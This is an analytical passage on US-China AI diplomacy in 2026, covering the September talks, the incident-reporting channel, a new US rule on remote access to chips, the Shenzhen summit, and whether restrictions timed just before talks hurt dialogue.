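The think tank proposed five results for the September talks: an emergency line, a definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group, a declaration that both countries would publish their latest research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. It acknowledged that distillation and export controls matter, but did not want them to take up the meeting.

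People inside the AI industry were also pressing for a slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. In September, Amodei called for global cooperation on the pace of development.

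In May, Anthropic had asked for tighter chip controls and a longer American lead. This is compatible with a request to slow down if one thinks a long lead makes Beijing more willing to agree. But in China, such a request from a company that also wants China further behind could look like an attempt to preserve the American advantage.

On 8 September, Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, rejected a pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress saw a small opening, because his objection might weaken if China agreed to take part.

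### The September agreement

The first round of AI talks took place in the United States by 21 September, alongside trade talks. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the AI talks and that the talks covered AI's risks and public benefits.

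These two men were far more senior than the officials who had led the Geneva talks in 2024. They were also their countries' main trade negotiators, and preparations for the next round took place within the trade talks. This arrangement makes it easier to bring an agreement to the leaders, but harder to keep AI safety separate from commercial disputes, as Xiao had wanted in May.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to convene by November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). Chinese media continued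 to refer to an AI dialogue.

The channel resembles both the emergency contacts Xiao had proposed three weeks earlier and the think tank's emergency line, although there is no evidence that either text influenced the leaders. It was the first new arrangement between the two governments on AI since their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and they reached it without any known concession on chips.

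The September talks went well, but they do not really test Xiao's advice about timing. Washington was more or less doing what she recommended, though not necessarily because of her advice. It had reversed the June order and had not carried out its threat of sanctions. It did issue a warning about Chinese distillation that month, but the warning imposed no restrictions.

In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a social media post by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, listed three subjects the November round should cover: common definitions and grades of risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider international framework in which more countries have a say. It cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. The reporting rules would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. Without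 answers to these questions, the channel would be almost useless in an emergency. The post partly answered Xiao's complaint that Beijing had no public agenda, though it came from a media account and not a ministry.

Bessent gave the American list in a speech on 10 November. Like the Chinese list, it included incident reporting but not chips. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was working yet.

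### A new chip rule before Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released its new rule on remote access to American chips. In May, Anthropic had complained that Chinese companies could train models on restricted chips by renting them in Southeast Asia. The rule closes much of that gap.

The United States now requires a licence for anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this can apply to chips already installed if the owner later rents them to Chinese customers above the limit. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for some American-linked companies.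 A Chinese laboratory that rents a few chips abroad for safety tests should stay below the limit, but a cautious data centre operator may still refuse it.

The rule also formally cancelled a Biden-era regulation that controlled the export of model weights as well as chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce that regulation, so this changed little in practice.

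The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, which was almost exactly the timing Xiao had advised against. The Treasury Department had directed and written it with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury secretary, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue opposite He Lifeng, was therefore also one of the people responsible for the restriction.

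Trump seemed to accept part of Xiao's reasoning. On the day of the announcement, when asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, American media reported that he had put off tougher limits on chips. Beijing may have seen the rule as the milder of two possible restrictions.

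China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and told him that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump's opening remarks did not mention chips, and neither did the Chinese summary, which promised more cooperation on AI.

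Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Until Beijing confirms the wording, the agreement is weaker than the narrower 2024 statement.

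In the same interview, Bessent said competition did not affect the military understanding. He also said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that American companies needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xiao had asked in May for this separation between managing risk and competing over capabilities. Bessent used it to defend both safety agreements and tighter chip restrictions, which suggests that Washington can accept her proposal more easily than the Chinese grievance behind it.

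The dates since May allow a rough check of her advice on timing.

| 2026 | Restriction or threat | Official contact |
|---|---|---|
| June | Order on two Anthropic models, later reversed | None on AI |
| July | Talk of sanctions after Kimi K3 | None on AI |
| September | Warning about distillation | First round of talks, then agreement on an incident channel |
| 16 to 19 November | New rule on remote access to chips | Presidents meet in Shenzhen |
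| 27 November | New rule in force | Date set for the next round |

The gap in June and July is consistent with the view that restrictions delay talks, but it is weak evidence because Beijing had never confirmed Bessent's timetable. In November, a serious new restriction immediately before a summit did not prevent the meeting or the promise to cooperate on AI.

Beijing had reasons unrelated to AI safety to stay calm. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, that China needed to stop export controls from escalating and that Trump was Xi's "best option". On this view, Beijing kept talking partly because of the controls. That may keep the talks going without making officials more willing to share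 what they know about their models.

Xiao's advice would also be hard to follow in a year like 2026. If "immediately" before a dialogue meant within a month, then between late August and the Miami summit Washington could have announced a restriction only in a window of about three and a half weeks, from late September to mid-October. The more often the two governments meet, the closer her request comes to a general freeze on new controls, which may be desirable but is a much larger concession than the one she describes.

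The November round will be a better test than the summit, because experts and officials have to settle details there that presidents can leave vague. United Daily News reported on 21 November, after the new chip rule had taken effect, that both governments had confirmed the round for 27 November. Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a model. Both articles predate the meeting, so they show that the plan survived the chip rule, but not whether the round took place, who attended or whether anyone raised chips.
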